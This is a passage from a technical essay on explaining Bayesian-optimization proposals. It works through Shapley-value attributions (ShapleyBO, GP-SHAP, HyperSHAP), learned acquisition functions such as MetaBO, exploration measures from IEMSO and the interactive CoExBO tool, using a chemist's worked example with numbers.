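share of score = share of mean + k × share of sd

In the example, fixing the temperature first raises the mean by 10 points, and fixing it second raises the mean by 12, so its share of the mean is the average, +11. It lowers the sd by 1 or 2 points, depending on the order, so its share of the sd is −1.5. By the same calculation, the catalyst's shares are +3 for the mean and +2.5 for the sd.

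| Parameter | Share of mean | Share of sd | Share of score, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | +11 | −1.5 | 9.5 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Catalyst | +3 | +2.5 | 5.5 | 8 | 15.5 |

At k = 2, the totals alone would suggest that the two parameters matter equally and for the same reason. The split shows that B's temperature gains 11 points from predicted yield and loses 3 from reduced uncertainty, while the catalyst gets 5 of its 8 points from uncertainty. The chemist can check both against what she knows. If she ran several reactions at this loading last year and never entered them, the model's uncertainty about the catalyst is out of date, and she should add those results before running B. If she doubts that yield rises with temperature, she can object to the predicted yield instead. Rodemann and colleagues simulate users who reject proposals based on the mean shares, using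 data from people wearing a back-support suit.

ShapleyBO can explain any proposal from a run. It takes the surrogate from that iteration, draws 1,000 random settings per parameter as a baseline, and computes each parameter's shares of the mean and the standard deviation separately. Both calculations have to use the same random draws, or the combined share of the score will be wrong.

ShapleyBO doesn't show when the search has stopped at a local optimum below the global one, because it compares the proposed experiment with an average rather than with the best alternative.

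Any acquisition function can supply the payoffs, so ShapleyBO can also divide expected improvement among the parameters. However, it cannot separate the result cleanly into exploitation and exploration. Expected improvement is the sum of two terms, (mean − best) × Φ(z) and sd × φ(z), and both depend on the mean and the sd because z contains both. At B, where the mean is 64 and the sd is 6, the terms are −0.95 and 1.45 with a best yield of 70. If the sd were 10, they would be −1.65 and 3.33. The first term, which might be read as exploitation, would fall by 0.7 even though the predicted yield had not changed.

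Averaging causes a second difficulty. For the confidence bound, the average score over a set of settings equals the score calculated from their average mean and average sd. At k = 2, both are 73.3 for A, B and C. For expected improvement, the average over the three candidates is 0.46, but the formula gives only 0.20 from their average mean and sd. Separate shares of the mean and the sd therefore do not determine the shares of expected improvement. Croppi left the extension to expected improvement for future work. Information gain about the whole function needs no split because it does not depend on the mean.

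### Tests on functions with known answers

Croppi's main test, which Rodemann and colleagues repeat in their paper, uses a function whose answer is easy to work out by hand:

f = θ₁² + 2θ₂² + 3θ₃² + 4θ₄², with each θ between −5.12 and 5.12

The aim is to minimize f, which has its minimum where all four parameters are zero. Below, the signs of the shares are flipped so that positive numbers favor a proposal. Rodemann and colleagues describe 30 runs of 60 evaluations each, at k = 1 and again at k = 10 (they write λ for k). Croppi's tables cover 64 proposals per run.

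At the optimum, the exact share of the mean for parameter j is j × 5.12²/3, because θ² averages 5.12²/3 over the range. The table compares these values with the average shares for proposal 59. The uncertainty columns already include the factor k.

| Parameter | Exact mean share | Mean, k = 1 | Uncertainty, k = 1 | Mean, k = 10 | Uncertainty, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 8.7 | 7.2 | −1.9 | 8.1 | −4.3 |
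| θ₂ | 17.5 | 14.6 | −2.5 | 16.2 | −8.1 |
| θ₃ | 26.2 | 24.6 | −3.5 | 25.3 | −13.0 |
| θ₄ | 35.0 | 36.6 | −4.0 | 37.0 | −18.2 |

The mean shares are in the right order and close to the exact values. The uncertainty shares are all negative, even at k = 10, where the score weights exploration heavily. By then the optimizer was working near the optimum, which it had already explored well. The proposals had an average sd of 2.1, against 14.3 for the whole search space at k = 1 and 6.5 at k = 10. Croppi calls this an exploration sacrifice, meaning that the selector trades information about uncertain settings for a good predicted outcome.

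The first ten proposals of the k = 10 runs look very different. On average, uncertainty added 41 to 47 points for each parameter, while the mean took away 2 to 11. (Two uncertainty entries in Croppi's table are missing minus signs, without which the totals don't add up.) More than 80% of the proposed values of θ₁ were at the edge of its range, which fits the pull towards the edges that Jarl and colleagues describe. The mean's contribution became larger than uncertainty's after about 10 proposals for θ₄ and about 25 for θ₁. At k = 1, the optimizer went almost straight to the optimum, and the shares hardly changed during the run.

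This test shows that the arithmetic works and that the shares track the shift from exploration to exploitation. However, the four parameters do not interact, so each mean share is just that parameter's own term compared with its average. The test therefore cannot show how well the method handles interactions, which were Croppi's main reason for choosing the method.

Croppi also tuned seven settings of a neural network for speech recognition, with k = 1. Proposals 95 and 108 gave nearly the same error, 22.22% and 22.25%, but had different learning rates, 0.0079 and 0.0041. The learning rate accounted for 17% of the mean part in proposal 95 and only 2% in proposal 108, where the model's uncertainty was also higher (an sd of 0.0011 against 0.0003). Croppi concludes that the selector was exploring the learning rate late in the run. A user who saw only the good result of proposal 108 might have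 attributed it to the new learning rate, although nearly all of it came from the other six settings.

### Noise is not exploration

The second test in the paper by Rodemann and colleagues has noise that varies with the setting. The function to minimize is θ₁² + 2θ₂², with both parameters between −15 and 15, and the noise is 30 × |θ₁ − 15| + 0.3 × |θ₂ − 15|. The paper describes this noise as growing with θ₁, but according to the formula it falls as θ₁ rises. Either way, θ₁ controls nearly all of it. A risk-averse user would prefer settings with reproducible results, so the acquisition function has a third term:

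score = mean + τ × sd − α × noise

Here τ plays the role of k, and α reflects how strongly the user wants to avoid noise. The sd is the epistemic part of the uncertainty and the noise is the aleatoric part. Since the score is still a weighted sum, ShapleyBO can split each share into three parts. These are averages over 30 runs of 60 iterations, with the factors τ and α already applied.

| Parameter | Mean | Epistemic (sd) | Aleatoric (noise) |
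|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | +48.5 | −4.2 | +87.3 |
| θ₂ | +157.7 | −6.9 | −0.2 |

As expected, θ₂ matters more for the mean and θ₁ matters far more for the noise. If the noise averages to zero, the exact mean shares at the optimum are 75 for θ₁ and 150 for θ₂. The lower value for θ₁ would be consistent with proposals that trade some of the outcome for less noise. In the first iteration, the reported mean share for θ₁ was 100, which is higher than is possible under the true function, so explanations from early in a run can be quite inaccurate.

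Rodemann and colleagues present the epistemic and aleatoric parts as two components of exploration, but this is misleading for the aleatoric part, which rewards settings with less noisy results. If a screen showed the sum of the two parts as "uncertainty", θ₁ would have a value of +83 and appear to drive exploration, although its epistemic share is negative. A chemist who wants to know whether an experiment was proposed in order to learn something needs to see them separately. Even a positive epistemic share does not prove that the experiment would be informative.

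An earlier version of the paper also splits epistemic uncertainty in two. Rodemann and colleagues measure uncertainty about the model itself by the spread of predictions from a set of Gaussian processes with different prior means. The method only works for functions of a single parameter, so it cannot yet divide this uncertainty among several parameters.

### Compared with what?

Every share depends on the baseline, which is the setting or set of settings that the software compares the proposal with. ShapleyBO draws its baseline from the whole search space, so it explains why B scores higher than a typical setting. The chemist is more likely to wonder why she should run B instead of A, the safe choice. To answer that, the software can use A as the baseline. Suppose the surrogate gives these predictions for A, B and the two settings that combine values from both.

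| Temperature | Catalyst | Mean | sd | Score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | 70 | 2 | 74 |
| B's | A's | 67 | 3 | 73 |
| A's | B's | 67 | 4 | 75 |
| B's | B's | 64 | 6 | 76 |

The shares for B change completely, although its mean, sd and score are the same as before. Each cell lists the mean part first, then the uncertainty part.

| Baseline | Temperature | Catalyst | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
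| Whole search space | +11 − 3 = +8 | +3 + 5 = +8 | 16 |
| Candidate A | −3 + 3 = 0 | −3 + 5 = +2 | 2 |

B's temperature raises the predicted yield by 11 points relative to an average setting but lowers it by 3 points relative to A. Both values are correct, but a chemist who takes the first as a reason to prefer B's temperature to A's would be wrong. A display of Shapley values should therefore always include its baseline.

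Croppi acknowledges that a baseline drawn from the whole space overstates the mean part and understates the uncertainty part. The selector usually proposes settings that are both better and less uncertain than average, so the uncertainty shares are often negative even when it is exploring. In the neural-network example, most parameters had negative uncertainty shares in proposal 61, even though its uncertainty was relatively high and its predicted error was poor. He advises reading a less negative share as more exploration.

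He also considers drawing the baseline from settings close to the proposal. This would make the uncertainty part more sensitive, but the shares would be smaller and harder to tell apart. The baseline would also change with every proposal, so shares from different iterations would not be comparable. For a single-point baseline, he suggests the default setting or the best setting so far. He regards the different baselines as complementary, which seems right because a baseline from the whole space suits a plot of an entire run, while a rival candidate is more useful for deciding which experiment to run next.

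### Correlated parameters

Drawing the unfixed parameters at random also assumes that they vary independently, which they often don't in past data. Suppose the yield depends only on temperature, the surrogate has learned this, and B's temperature is worth 14 points. If the software draws temperature and loading independently, temperature gets all 14 points and loading gets none. But if the chemist always used high loadings in her hot runs, and the software draws the unfixed parameters only from combinations like those, fixing the loading effectively fixes the temperature too. Then v is 64 whether the software fixes the temperature, the loading or both, and each parameter gets 7 points, even though the surrogate's predictions don't depend on the loading.

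Independent draws are usually the better choice for explaining a selector, since the selector can combine any temperature with any loading. They are a worse choice when some combinations are impossible, such as when the catalyst does not dissolve in cold solvent, because the average then includes predictions for experiments that nobody could run. A single-point baseline avoids the independence assumption, but it can also create impossible combinations, such as B's temperature with A's loading.

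### Kernel, sampling error and cost

The uncertainty part also depends heavily on the kernel. In the earlier example, after the chemist's single experiment, a setting whose yield had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured one had an sd of 6.2. If the kernel gave a correlation of 0.95, the sd would be 3.6. At k = 2, that lowers the score by 5 points, as much as the whole uncertainty part of the catalyst's share. Rodemann and colleagues don't test how stable the shares are when the kernel, the noise or the random seed changes, and leave this to future work.

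A different surrogate can change the explanation. Croppi explained proposal 95 from the neural-network run twice, once with the surrogate that had proposed it and once with the final surrogate, which had seen all the data. Most mean shares barely changed, but the learning rate's share fell from 0.010 to 0.007 and that of the maximum number of units rose from 0.009 to 0.012, so the two swapped places in the ranking. He recommends treating mean shares as an indication of importance, not as proof.

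Exact Shapley values need a payoff for every subset of parameters. With 4 parameters there are 16 subsets, but with 20, about the most that Bayesian optimization handles well, there are more than a million. ShapleyBO therefore estimates the shares by sampling. To estimate the share of the catalyst, the software repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a random setting from the baseline and a random order of the parameters.
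2. Build a mixed setting that takes the proposed values for the catalyst and every parameter before it in the order, and the random values for the rest.
3. Build a second mixed setting that is the same except for the catalyst, which takes its random value.
4. Record the difference between the two scores.

The average difference is the estimated share. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples.

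Croppi proposes a simple check on whether there are enough samples. The estimated shares should add up to the proposal's score minus the average score, and the amount by which they miss is the error. If this error is smaller than the smallest gap between any two parameters' shares, adding all of it to one parameter would not change the ranking. In the neural-network example, he tried sample sizes from 100 to 20,000, and only 20,000 passed. The check can miss errors in individual shares, because they can cancel in the total. Also, when two shares are tied, as they are at 8 points each for B, no number of samples can settle their ranking.

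Explaining a proposal takes little time compared with a chemistry experiment that lasts a day. With 20,000 samples, explaining one proposal took Croppi's computer 243 seconds, and explaining the whole run took about two hours on four cores.

### How sure is the model of its own explanation?

ShapleyBO gives the catalyst a mean share of +3, but that share is uncertain because it is calculated from the surrogate's uncertain yield predictions. *Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) presents GP-SHAP, a method for calculating this uncertainty. GP-SHAP explains the predicted yield, not the acquisition score.

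Under a Gaussian process, the average yield for each subset of fixed parameters has a normal distribution, and these averages vary together. Each share is a weighted sum of them, so it also has a normal distribution. For the catalyst in the two-parameter example,

share = ½ [v(catalyst) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(temperature)]

where each v is now an uncertain average yield. Chau and colleagues show that the center of the resulting distribution is the ordinary Shapley value of the predicted mean, so temperature keeps its +11 and the catalyst its +3. GP-SHAP adds a standard deviation to each. If the catalyst's share had an sd of 5, there would be a 27% chance, under the model, that the true share was negative. The chemist would then be wise not to draw conclusions about the catalyst from the +3.

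The sd of the difference between two yields depends on how strongly the yields are correlated. Suppose the model's prediction of the yield has an sd of 6 at each of two loadings. If the two yields are uncorrelated, the difference between them has an sd of 8.5, but if their correlation is 0.9, the sd is only 2.7. Both yields can therefore be uncertain even when it is fairly clear which loading is better.

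Chau and colleagues prove that the variance of an input's share of a prediction is generally not the same as the input's share of the prediction's variance. ShapleyBO's +2.5 for the catalyst measures how much the proposed loading raises the standard deviation of the prediction, not how uncertain the catalyst's +3 is. If the software prints the two numbers side by side under "mean" and "uncertainty", many readers will misread them as 3 ± 2.5.

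An extension, BayesGP-SHAP, also accounts for the error from sampling only some of the subsets. Both versions draw values for the unfixed parameters from the distribution of the data, so in the earlier example with correlated parameters the catalyst would get its 7 points. When the data are past experiments from an optimization run, they cluster around good settings, so the shares are relative to what the chemist usually runs, not to the whole search space. The battery-design system by Adachi and colleagues bases its explanations on GP-SHAP.

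### Interactions and HyperSHAP

A single share per parameter hides interactions. In the chemist's example, fixing the temperature alone adds 10 points to the mean, fixing the catalyst alone adds 2, and fixing both adds 14. The remaining 2 points come from the combination, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two parameters. For the sd, the effects are −1 for temperature, +3 for the catalyst and −1 for the combination. At k = 2, the interaction adds 2 points to the score through the mean and subtracts 2 through the sd, so its net effect on the score is zero.

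HyperSHAP, by Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, shows interactions separately. It is a post-hoc tool for people who tune machine-learning models, and it divides a measure of the model's performance instead of an acquisition score. It defines five games that explain a single configuration, a whole space of settings or the bias of an optimizer. HyperSHAP measures how much performance a user could gain by tuning a setting, whereas many older importance measures show how much performance varies with it. The potential gain is more useful for deciding where to use a limited budget. In the benchmarks, some interactions involved more than two settings, which a chart with one bar per setting cannot show.

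For ShapleyBO, each payoff is a quick prediction from the surrogate, but for HyperSHAP it can take a complete tuning run. *ShapleIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by treating the calculation of Shapley values as a problem in experimental design. It fits a Gaussian process to the payoffs calculated so far, then evaluates the subset with the highest expected information gain about the Shapley values. In tests with 8 to 101 players, this gave more accurate estimates than the best existing methods when only a small number of subsets could be evaluated. As with information gain about the whole function, the gain from a subset does not depend on its payoff, so earlier payoffs affect the choice of the next subset only when the software refits the kernel.

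## Explaining a selector whose rule is not written down

ShapleyBO only needs a score for each setting, so the chemist could also run it on a learned selector, where a neural network computes the score. It would still give her a share for the temperature and one for the catalyst. But she could no longer split either share into a yield part and an uncertainty part, and she would not know what one point of the score meant.

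### A network in place of the formula

Volpp, Fröhlich and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization*, describe a learned selector called MetaBO. It keeps the Gaussian process and the rest of the loop, and replaces only the acquisition function:

score(x) = network(mean(x), sd(x), x, t, T)

Here t is the number of the current experiment and T is the total budget. The network scores one candidate at a time. Because x is among the inputs, the network can learn that certain temperatures are worth trying regardless of what the surrogate predicts. The inputs t and T allow it to explore early in a run and exploit late.

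The aim, which *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* shares, is to carry over what earlier related tasks have in common. Volpp and colleagues train the network by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. One training run goes like this:

1. Draw a function from the set of training tasks, for example a simulation of the same apparatus with slightly different physical constants.
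2. Score a coarse grid of settings, plus the peaks that a local search finds from the best grid points.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, each proportional to exp(score), and draw one setting at random.
4. Evaluate the function there, update the Gaussian process, and record the reward, which is minus the gap between the function's true maximum and the best value found so far.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then adjust the network so that choices with better rewards become more likely.

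After training, the network stays fixed and the selector proposes the setting with the highest score. The reward has no term for information, but the network can still learn to gather it when that shortens the search, because a poor result uses up an experiment without changing the best value so far.

Volpp and colleagues tested MetaBO on a real machine by tuning four settings of a controller that balances a pendulum upright. They trained the network on a simulation that left out friction, with masses and lengths between 75% and 125% of the measured ones. On the hardware, MetaBO consistently found a working controller in fewer than ten experiments, while expected improvement and an older transfer method did not reliably find one in 25.

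Later designs change both the inputs and the training. *BOFormer* (Hung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) optimizes several outcomes at once. For each outcome, its network takes the mean, the standard deviation, the best value so far and the fraction of the budget used. It also needs the history of the run, because two candidates with identical predictions can improve the set of best trade-offs by different amounts, depending on what the run has already found.

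In *IQS-BO*, Geminiani and Klein (2026) train a network without rewards. It learns to predict the best candidate on synthetic functions, where the true best is known. One version takes the Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation as inputs, and another takes only the raw measurements and the candidates. The training objective covers only the next experiment and does not account for the remaining budget, which Geminiani and Klein list as something to improve.

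### What the chemist can no longer check

The chemist can check an upper confidence bound by hand, but not a MetaBO score. She also cannot split the MetaBO score into a sum of separate terms, because the effect of the standard deviation on the score can depend on the mean, the location and the budget.

MetaBO's scores also have no unit, whereas an upper confidence bound is in points of yield and an information gain is in nats. The scores have meaning only relative to each other, so adding 100 to every candidate's score would not change the probabilities in step 3. Training would draw a candidate e ≈ 2.7 times as often as one that scored 1 lower, but after training only the ranking of the scores matters.

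Shapley values, too, depend on the scale of the network's output and not just on its choices. Suppose A has a score of 0. Replacing A's mean with B's raises the score to 1, replacing its standard deviation with B's raises it to 3, and replacing both raises it to 4. The mean's share of the increase is then 25%. A second network that returned exp(score) would make the same proposals, but the mean's share would be 34%.

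Designers can avoid this problem by training the network to predict something meaningful. IQS-BO's network outputs the probability that a candidate is the best in the available set. BOFormer's score estimates future rewards, each measuring the gain in the quality of the trade-offs relative to the gap that remains. *α-PFN* (2026) uses a network to speed up entropy search, a rule that scores an experiment by its expected information about the optimum, so users can compare the network's output with the slower calculation.

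A candidate's probability of being best still depends on the other candidates. IQS-BO's candidate set mixes points spread over the whole space with small variations on the best settings so far. When Geminiani and Klein used only spread-out points, the method did worse than the original in 84% to 88% of paired runs. Some of the selector's skill at refining good settings therefore comes from the program that generates the candidates, and an explanation of the network alone would miss this.

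Published explanations of learned selectors are rare. A brief arXiv search on 4 December 2026 found only two, an appendix on MetaBO and another on IQS-BO. The rest of this section is therefore mostly about possible approaches, with those two as the main evidence.

### Attributing the score to the network's inputs

A learned selector scores a temperature in two steps. The surrogate turns the temperature and loading into a mean and an sd, and then the network turns these into a score. A Shapley value for temperature covers both steps, so a large one may mean that the surrogate predicts a good yield at that temperature, that it is uncertain there, or that the network favors that temperature because it worked in the training tasks. Computing Shapley values for the mean, the sd, the location and the budget instead isolates the network's step, so it tells the chemist more about the selector.

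Volpp and colleagues also trained a version of MetaBO without the location input, which performed at least as well as expected improvement on functions with no particular structure. Suppose the chemist uses a selector of that kind, and the software computes these scores for A, B and the two mixtures of their inputs. (The numbers are invented.)

| Mean from | sd from | Score, 20 experiments left | Score, 3 experiments left |
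|---|---|---|---|
| A (70) | A (2) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B (64) | A (2) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A (70) | B (6) | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| B (64) | B (6) | 1.6 | 0.2 |

With 20 experiments left, B leads A by 0.6. The mean contributes −0.7 to that lead and the sd contributes +1.3. With 3 left, B trails by 1.3, with −1.45 from the mean and +0.15 from the sd. The selector gives a large bonus for uncertainty when enough experiments remain to make use of the result, and almost none at the end. The chemist could learn this without knowing the network's weights.

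The budget is the same for every candidate, so the software gives it no share of the difference between B and A. Its effect appears only when the software repeats the comparison with a different budget. Comparing A's score of 1.0 with its score of 1.5 would also be a mistake, because MetaBO's scores are meaningful only relative to those of other candidates at the same step.

The network's score may be meaningless for mixtures unlike any in the training tasks, such as one with a very high mean and a very large sd late in a run. Checking that the mixtures fall within the range covered in training would catch the worst cases.

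A second problem is more serious for anyone who wants to know whether the selector is exploring. In the MetaBO appendix, Volpp and colleagues train the network on a family of curves with one adjustable quantity:

f(x) = h × exp(−(x − 0.2)² / 0.02) + 2 × exp(−(x − h)² / 0.0002) − 1

Each curve has a low, wide bump at x = 0.2 and a tall, narrow peak at x = h, where h is between 0.6 and 0.9. The curve's value at x = 0.2 is h − 1, so measuring it reveals where the peak is. For example, a reading of −0.3 means that the peak is at 0.7. The network learned to run its first experiment near 0.2, where the value is never above −0.1, and then to go to the peak, where the value is about 1.

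Before that first experiment, the Gaussian process has the same mean and sd everywhere, so all the differences between candidates' scores come from location and the sd's share is zero. Yet the experiment's only purpose is to gain information. An experiment at x = 0.5 would have the same sd but would be almost useless, because the readings there differ by only about 0.003 across the whole family of curves. A chemist who used the sd's share to measure exploration would conclude that the selector was not exploring at all. Deciding whether it seeks information requires tests of its behavior, which a later section covers.

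For some selectors, attribution to inputs helps little because the inputs are hard to interpret. The selector in *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (2026) uses the internal representations of a pretrained surrogate instead of a mean and standard deviation that a chemist could recognize. The selector in *In-Context Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) maps the run's history and a set of candidates directly to scores. It also learns to predict outcomes as a side task, and software could display those predictions next to a proposal, but the scores need not depend on them in any simple way.

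### Fitting a formula to the choices

Another approach is distillation, which means fitting a small, readable model to the network's choices. Geminiani and Klein did this for the version of IQS-BO that has no surrogate. They took 2,400 situations from optimization runs on ten three-parameter test problems. For each situation, they fitted a Gaussian process to the measurements and computed the mean and sd of every candidate. Then they searched for the weight k (they write w) at which "choose the highest mean + k × sd" best reproduced the network's choices.

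The best-fitting k fell from 0.56 after 10 measurements to 0.04 after 100, when the selector behaved as if it ignored uncertainty. k fell similarly when Geminiani and Klein fitted it to the candidates that were actually best, which suggests that the network had learned how often an uncertain candidate turns out to be the best one. The fitted weight for expected improvement fell much more slowly.

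A chemist can use this kind of summary. Between A, B and C, a selector with k = 0.56 would propose A, since the recommendation switches to B only at k = 1.5. If she is used to software with k = 2, she should expect this selector to take fewer risks.

But even the best-fitting formula can fit badly. One check is to count how often the formula and the network pick the same candidate in new runs, though a high count can mislead. If they agree on 36 of 40 proposals, the fidelity is 90%, but the four disagreements might be the first four experiments, where exploration matters most. A formula that uses only the mean and sd would also fail on the curves with two bumps. It rates all candidates equally before the first experiment, and it cannot express the second choice, for which the network has to combine the predicted mean with the location.

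A small decision tree could include the budget and the location. Its rule might be "if more than 10 experiments remain, choose the highest sd among candidates with a mean above 60; otherwise choose the highest mean." The chemist's own 40 proposals would be too few to fit such a tree reliably, but a selector is a program, so she can run it on thousands of simulated situations. These should resemble her own process, because a tree that matches the network on smooth simulated functions may not match it on a reaction whose yield drops sharply above 90 °C.

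It is also worth running the simple rule in place of the network to see whether the results get worse. Volpp and colleagues did something close to this. They built two readable rules from the best settings of 50 earlier tasks:

- One takes a weighted average of an upper confidence bound with k = 2 and a map of where the earlier best settings were.
- The other tries one of the earlier best settings with some probability, and otherwise uses expected improvement.

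They tuned both rules on the test functions, which gives the rules an unfair advantage, but MetaBO still outperformed them on all three functions. They conclude that the network does more than combine a standard formula with a memory of good places. That seems right for these two rules, although there could be a better formula that nobody tried.

*SymTorch* (2026) could make such a search easier. It records the inputs and outputs of part of a neural network, then uses symbolic regression, which Segel and colleagues applied to tuning results, to find formulas of increasing complexity. The user picks a formula and can replace the original part of the network with it. The paper tests this on standard prediction tasks and arithmetic in language models, but not on selectors.

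A laboratory that wants a readable rule might do better to learn one from the start. *FunBO* (2024) uses a language model to write acquisition functions as computer code, tests them on a set of functions, and gives the formula for each one found. Aglietti, Ktena and colleagues report that these rules beat established general-purpose ones and compete with rules customized to a particular type of function.

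In *Pre-training of Bayesian Optimization Algorithm through Bayesian Optimization*, Katayama, Hunt and colleagues (2026) are more conservative, keeping an existing rule and choosing only its few parameters. Their software draws many possible functions from the Gaussian process fitted to the first experiments, runs the whole optimization on each, and looks for the parameters with the smallest total shortfall. The chemist could then look up k again and would also know why it had that value. The estimate is only as good as the Gaussian process, and its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of simulated functions.

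### Measuring the choices alone

The third approach looks only at the experiments the selector proposes, not at how it chooses them. *Building Trust in Black-box Optimization* (Nezami and Anahideh, 2026) offers a set of thirteen measures called IEMSO. Five need only the settings, so they apply to any selector, including one a company keeps secret. The others need the surrogate's predictions or the measured outcomes.

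**Coordinate coverage** is the range of values tried for a parameter, divided by its allowed range. If the chemist may use 20 to 120 °C and has tried temperatures from 60 to 110 °C, the coverage is 0.5. Nezami and Anahideh take a value near 1 to mean that the run has sufficiently explored the range. This is too generous, because two experiments at opposite corners of the search space give a coverage of 1 for every parameter, with nothing tried in between.

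**Distance from earlier points** has two versions. For a single proposal, it is the average straight-line distance to all earlier experiments. For a batch, it is the distance from each proposal to its nearest earlier experiment, averaged over the batch. The second version is better because the first can give a new experiment and an exact repeat the same score. With earlier experiments at 0 and 1, proposals at 0.5 and 1 both have an average distance of 0.5, but their nearest distances are 0.5 and 0.

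**Batch diversity** is the determinant of a table of similarities between the proposals in a batch. For two proposals at distance d it comes to

diversity = 1 − exp(−d²/s²)

where s sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Two identical proposals have a diversity of 0, and two distant ones have a diversity near 1. This resembles the information gain of a batch, which also uses a determinant, but the information gain starts from what the model already knows. The diversity measure leaves out earlier experiments, so a batch can score highly even if every proposal in it sits right next to an old one.

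**The exploration–exploitation hypervolume** combines the surrogate's mean and variance into one number for a batch. Nezami and Anahideh minimize their outcome. With the sign of the mean converted, the published formula is

hypervolume = Σ (mean − worst mean) × (worst variance − sd²)

where the sum runs over the batch and the two "worst" values are reference points. The paper calls the variance the exploration metric, but in this formula a higher variance lowers the score. Taking 40 as the worst mean and 121 as the worst variance gives these values for the chemist's three candidates:

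| Candidate | Mean | sd | Hypervolume as published | With variance rewarded instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 3,510 | 120 |
| B | 64 | 6 | 2,040 | 864 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 210 | 1,000 |

The last column uses (mean − 40) × sd², which would reward exploration, and it reverses the order. The published measure is highest for A, a setting with a good prediction and little uncertainty, so a high value cannot show that a selector balances exploration with exploitation. The formula also counts overlapping areas more than once. A batch of A and B gets 5,550, although B's rectangle lies entirely inside A's and together they cover 3,510.

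Nezami and Anahideh tested the measures on standard test functions and on two larger benchmarks, a 14-parameter problem in which two robot hands push objects and a 60-parameter problem of steering a rover. Batches ranged from 4 to 50 proposals. All five selectors were fixed and there were no human participants, so the study doesn't show how the measures would look for a learned selector or whether engineers would understand them.

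The most detailed comparison is between the batch versions of expected improvement and the upper confidence bound, started from the same initial experiments. The confidence bound found a better result on both the robot task and a six-parameter test function. On the robot task, its later batches were more diverse and farther from earlier experiments, and Nezami and Anahideh credit its success to this extra exploration. On the test function, expected improvement explored more, and they attribute its worse result to too much exploration. Both accounts could be true, but if more exploration can explain both a better and a worse result, the measures describe the two runs without predicting which selector will do better. They also report that the confidence bound balanced exploration and exploitation better in both cases, but that result depends on the hypervolume and is hard to interpret unless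 their software used a different formula from the one in the paper.

### Distance is not information

In the last rounds of the robot task, max-value entropy search chose experiments closer to earlier ones than the other selectors did, so Nezami and Anahideh call it "more exploitative." But it scores an experiment by how much information it is expected to give about the best achievable outcome. Late in a run, the most informative experiment may well be close to the best ones so far.

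A small example shows how far apart distance and information can be. Suppose the yield depends strongly on temperature and hardly at all on stirring speed. A Gaussian process would represent this with a short length scale for temperature, say 0.1, and a long one for stirring speed, say 10. (The length scale is the distance over which yields stay correlated.) With a prior sd of 1, a common choice of kernel is

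c(x, x′) = exp(−½ [(temperature difference / 0.1)² + (speed difference / 10)²])

The chemist has made one noise-free measurement at (0, 0), in rescaled units. P is a new experiment at (0, 1), with the same temperature and a different stirring speed. Q is at (0.2, 0), with a slightly different temperature and the same speed. The standard deviation at a new setting is then √(1 − c²).

| | P = (0, 1) | Q = (0.2, 0) |
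|---|---|---|
| Distance from the earlier experiment | 1 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with the earlier experiment | 0.995 | 0.135 |
| sd | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Information gain if new measurements have a noise sd of 0.1 (nats) | 0.35 | 2.30 |

P is five times as far away as Q, so both IEMSO distance measures would rate it as more exploratory. But the model can already predict P's result almost exactly, while its prediction for Q is very uncertain. A selector could keep its average distance high for a whole run by varying the stirring speed, even though those experiments would provide very little information.

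Dividing each difference by its length scale fixes the problem in this example, putting P 0.1 away and Q 2 away. However, if the model has wrongly concluded that stirring speed hardly matters, the rescaled distance will hide the fact that the chemist has never varied it, while the plain distance and the coverage will still show it.

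## Interactive tools for chemists and engineers

A few research systems explain each proposal on screen while the run continues and let the chemist respond. One is CoExBO (Collaborative and Explainable Bayesian Optimization), a battery-design system by Adachi and colleagues.

### One round with CoExBO

Before the run, the user compares random pairs of settings (100 pairs in the tests) and picks the setting in each pair that they think is more likely to be the best. The software fits a Gaussian process to these choices to estimate the probability that the user would prefer any setting to any other. A setting's preference score is the average of this probability over all other settings, so a setting that would win 7 out of 10 comparisons scores about 0.7.

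Each round then has four steps:

1. The software finds the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. It also finds a second setting, which maximizes the same kind of score after the user's preferences have gone into it.
2. It shows both candidates, with maps of the models and bar charts of the Shapley values.
3. The user picks one, and the answer goes into the preference model.
4. The laboratory runs the chosen experiment. The software updates the surrogate and reports the probability that the user picked the better candidate.

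In the published example, each candidate is a list of five numbers. The user asks to see the underlying models and gets four maps showing the mean and standard deviation of the surrogate and of the preference model. She chooses the preference-weighted candidate because it lies in a more uncertain region. The experiment returns 2.510, and the software displays a congratulatory message and a 0.761 ± 0.201 probability of a correct answer.

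A map can show only two parameters, so the software has to choose them. It averages each parameter's Shapley value over the two candidates and picks the two parameters with the highest averages. This can hide the most important parameter. If temperature adds 8 points to one candidate's score and subtracts 8 from the other's, its average is zero, so the maps may leave it out even though it is the main difference between the candidates. Averaging the absolute Shapley values would fix this.

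The bar charts show each parameter's share of the score, the mean and the standard deviation for both candidates. In one of the battery examples, the standard candidate had the higher total score, but the lithium salt had the largest share for the preference-weighted candidate, as the chemistry would suggest. Adachi and colleagues count this in favor of the preference-weighted candidate, but the software used the expert's own preferences to find it, so some agreement with the expert's views is built in.

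The final message also needs care. Suppose the chemist chose B over A, and B yielded 68%. As in the earlier calculation, the surrogate now predicts 67.6 for B (sd 1.9) and still predicts 70 for A (sd 2). CoExBO's formula then gives a 24% probability that she chose correctly. Nobody has run A, so this number comes entirely from the surrogate.

It also measures only which setting has the higher yield. At k = 2, B was the right experiment to run because it had the higher score, and it reduced the uncertainty far more than A would have. Yet she would still get a message that she had probably chosen wrong. The user in the published example said she was exploring, but the software graded her on the outcome. A chemist who follows this feedback for forty rounds will learn to pick safe experiments.

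### Mixing preferences into the score

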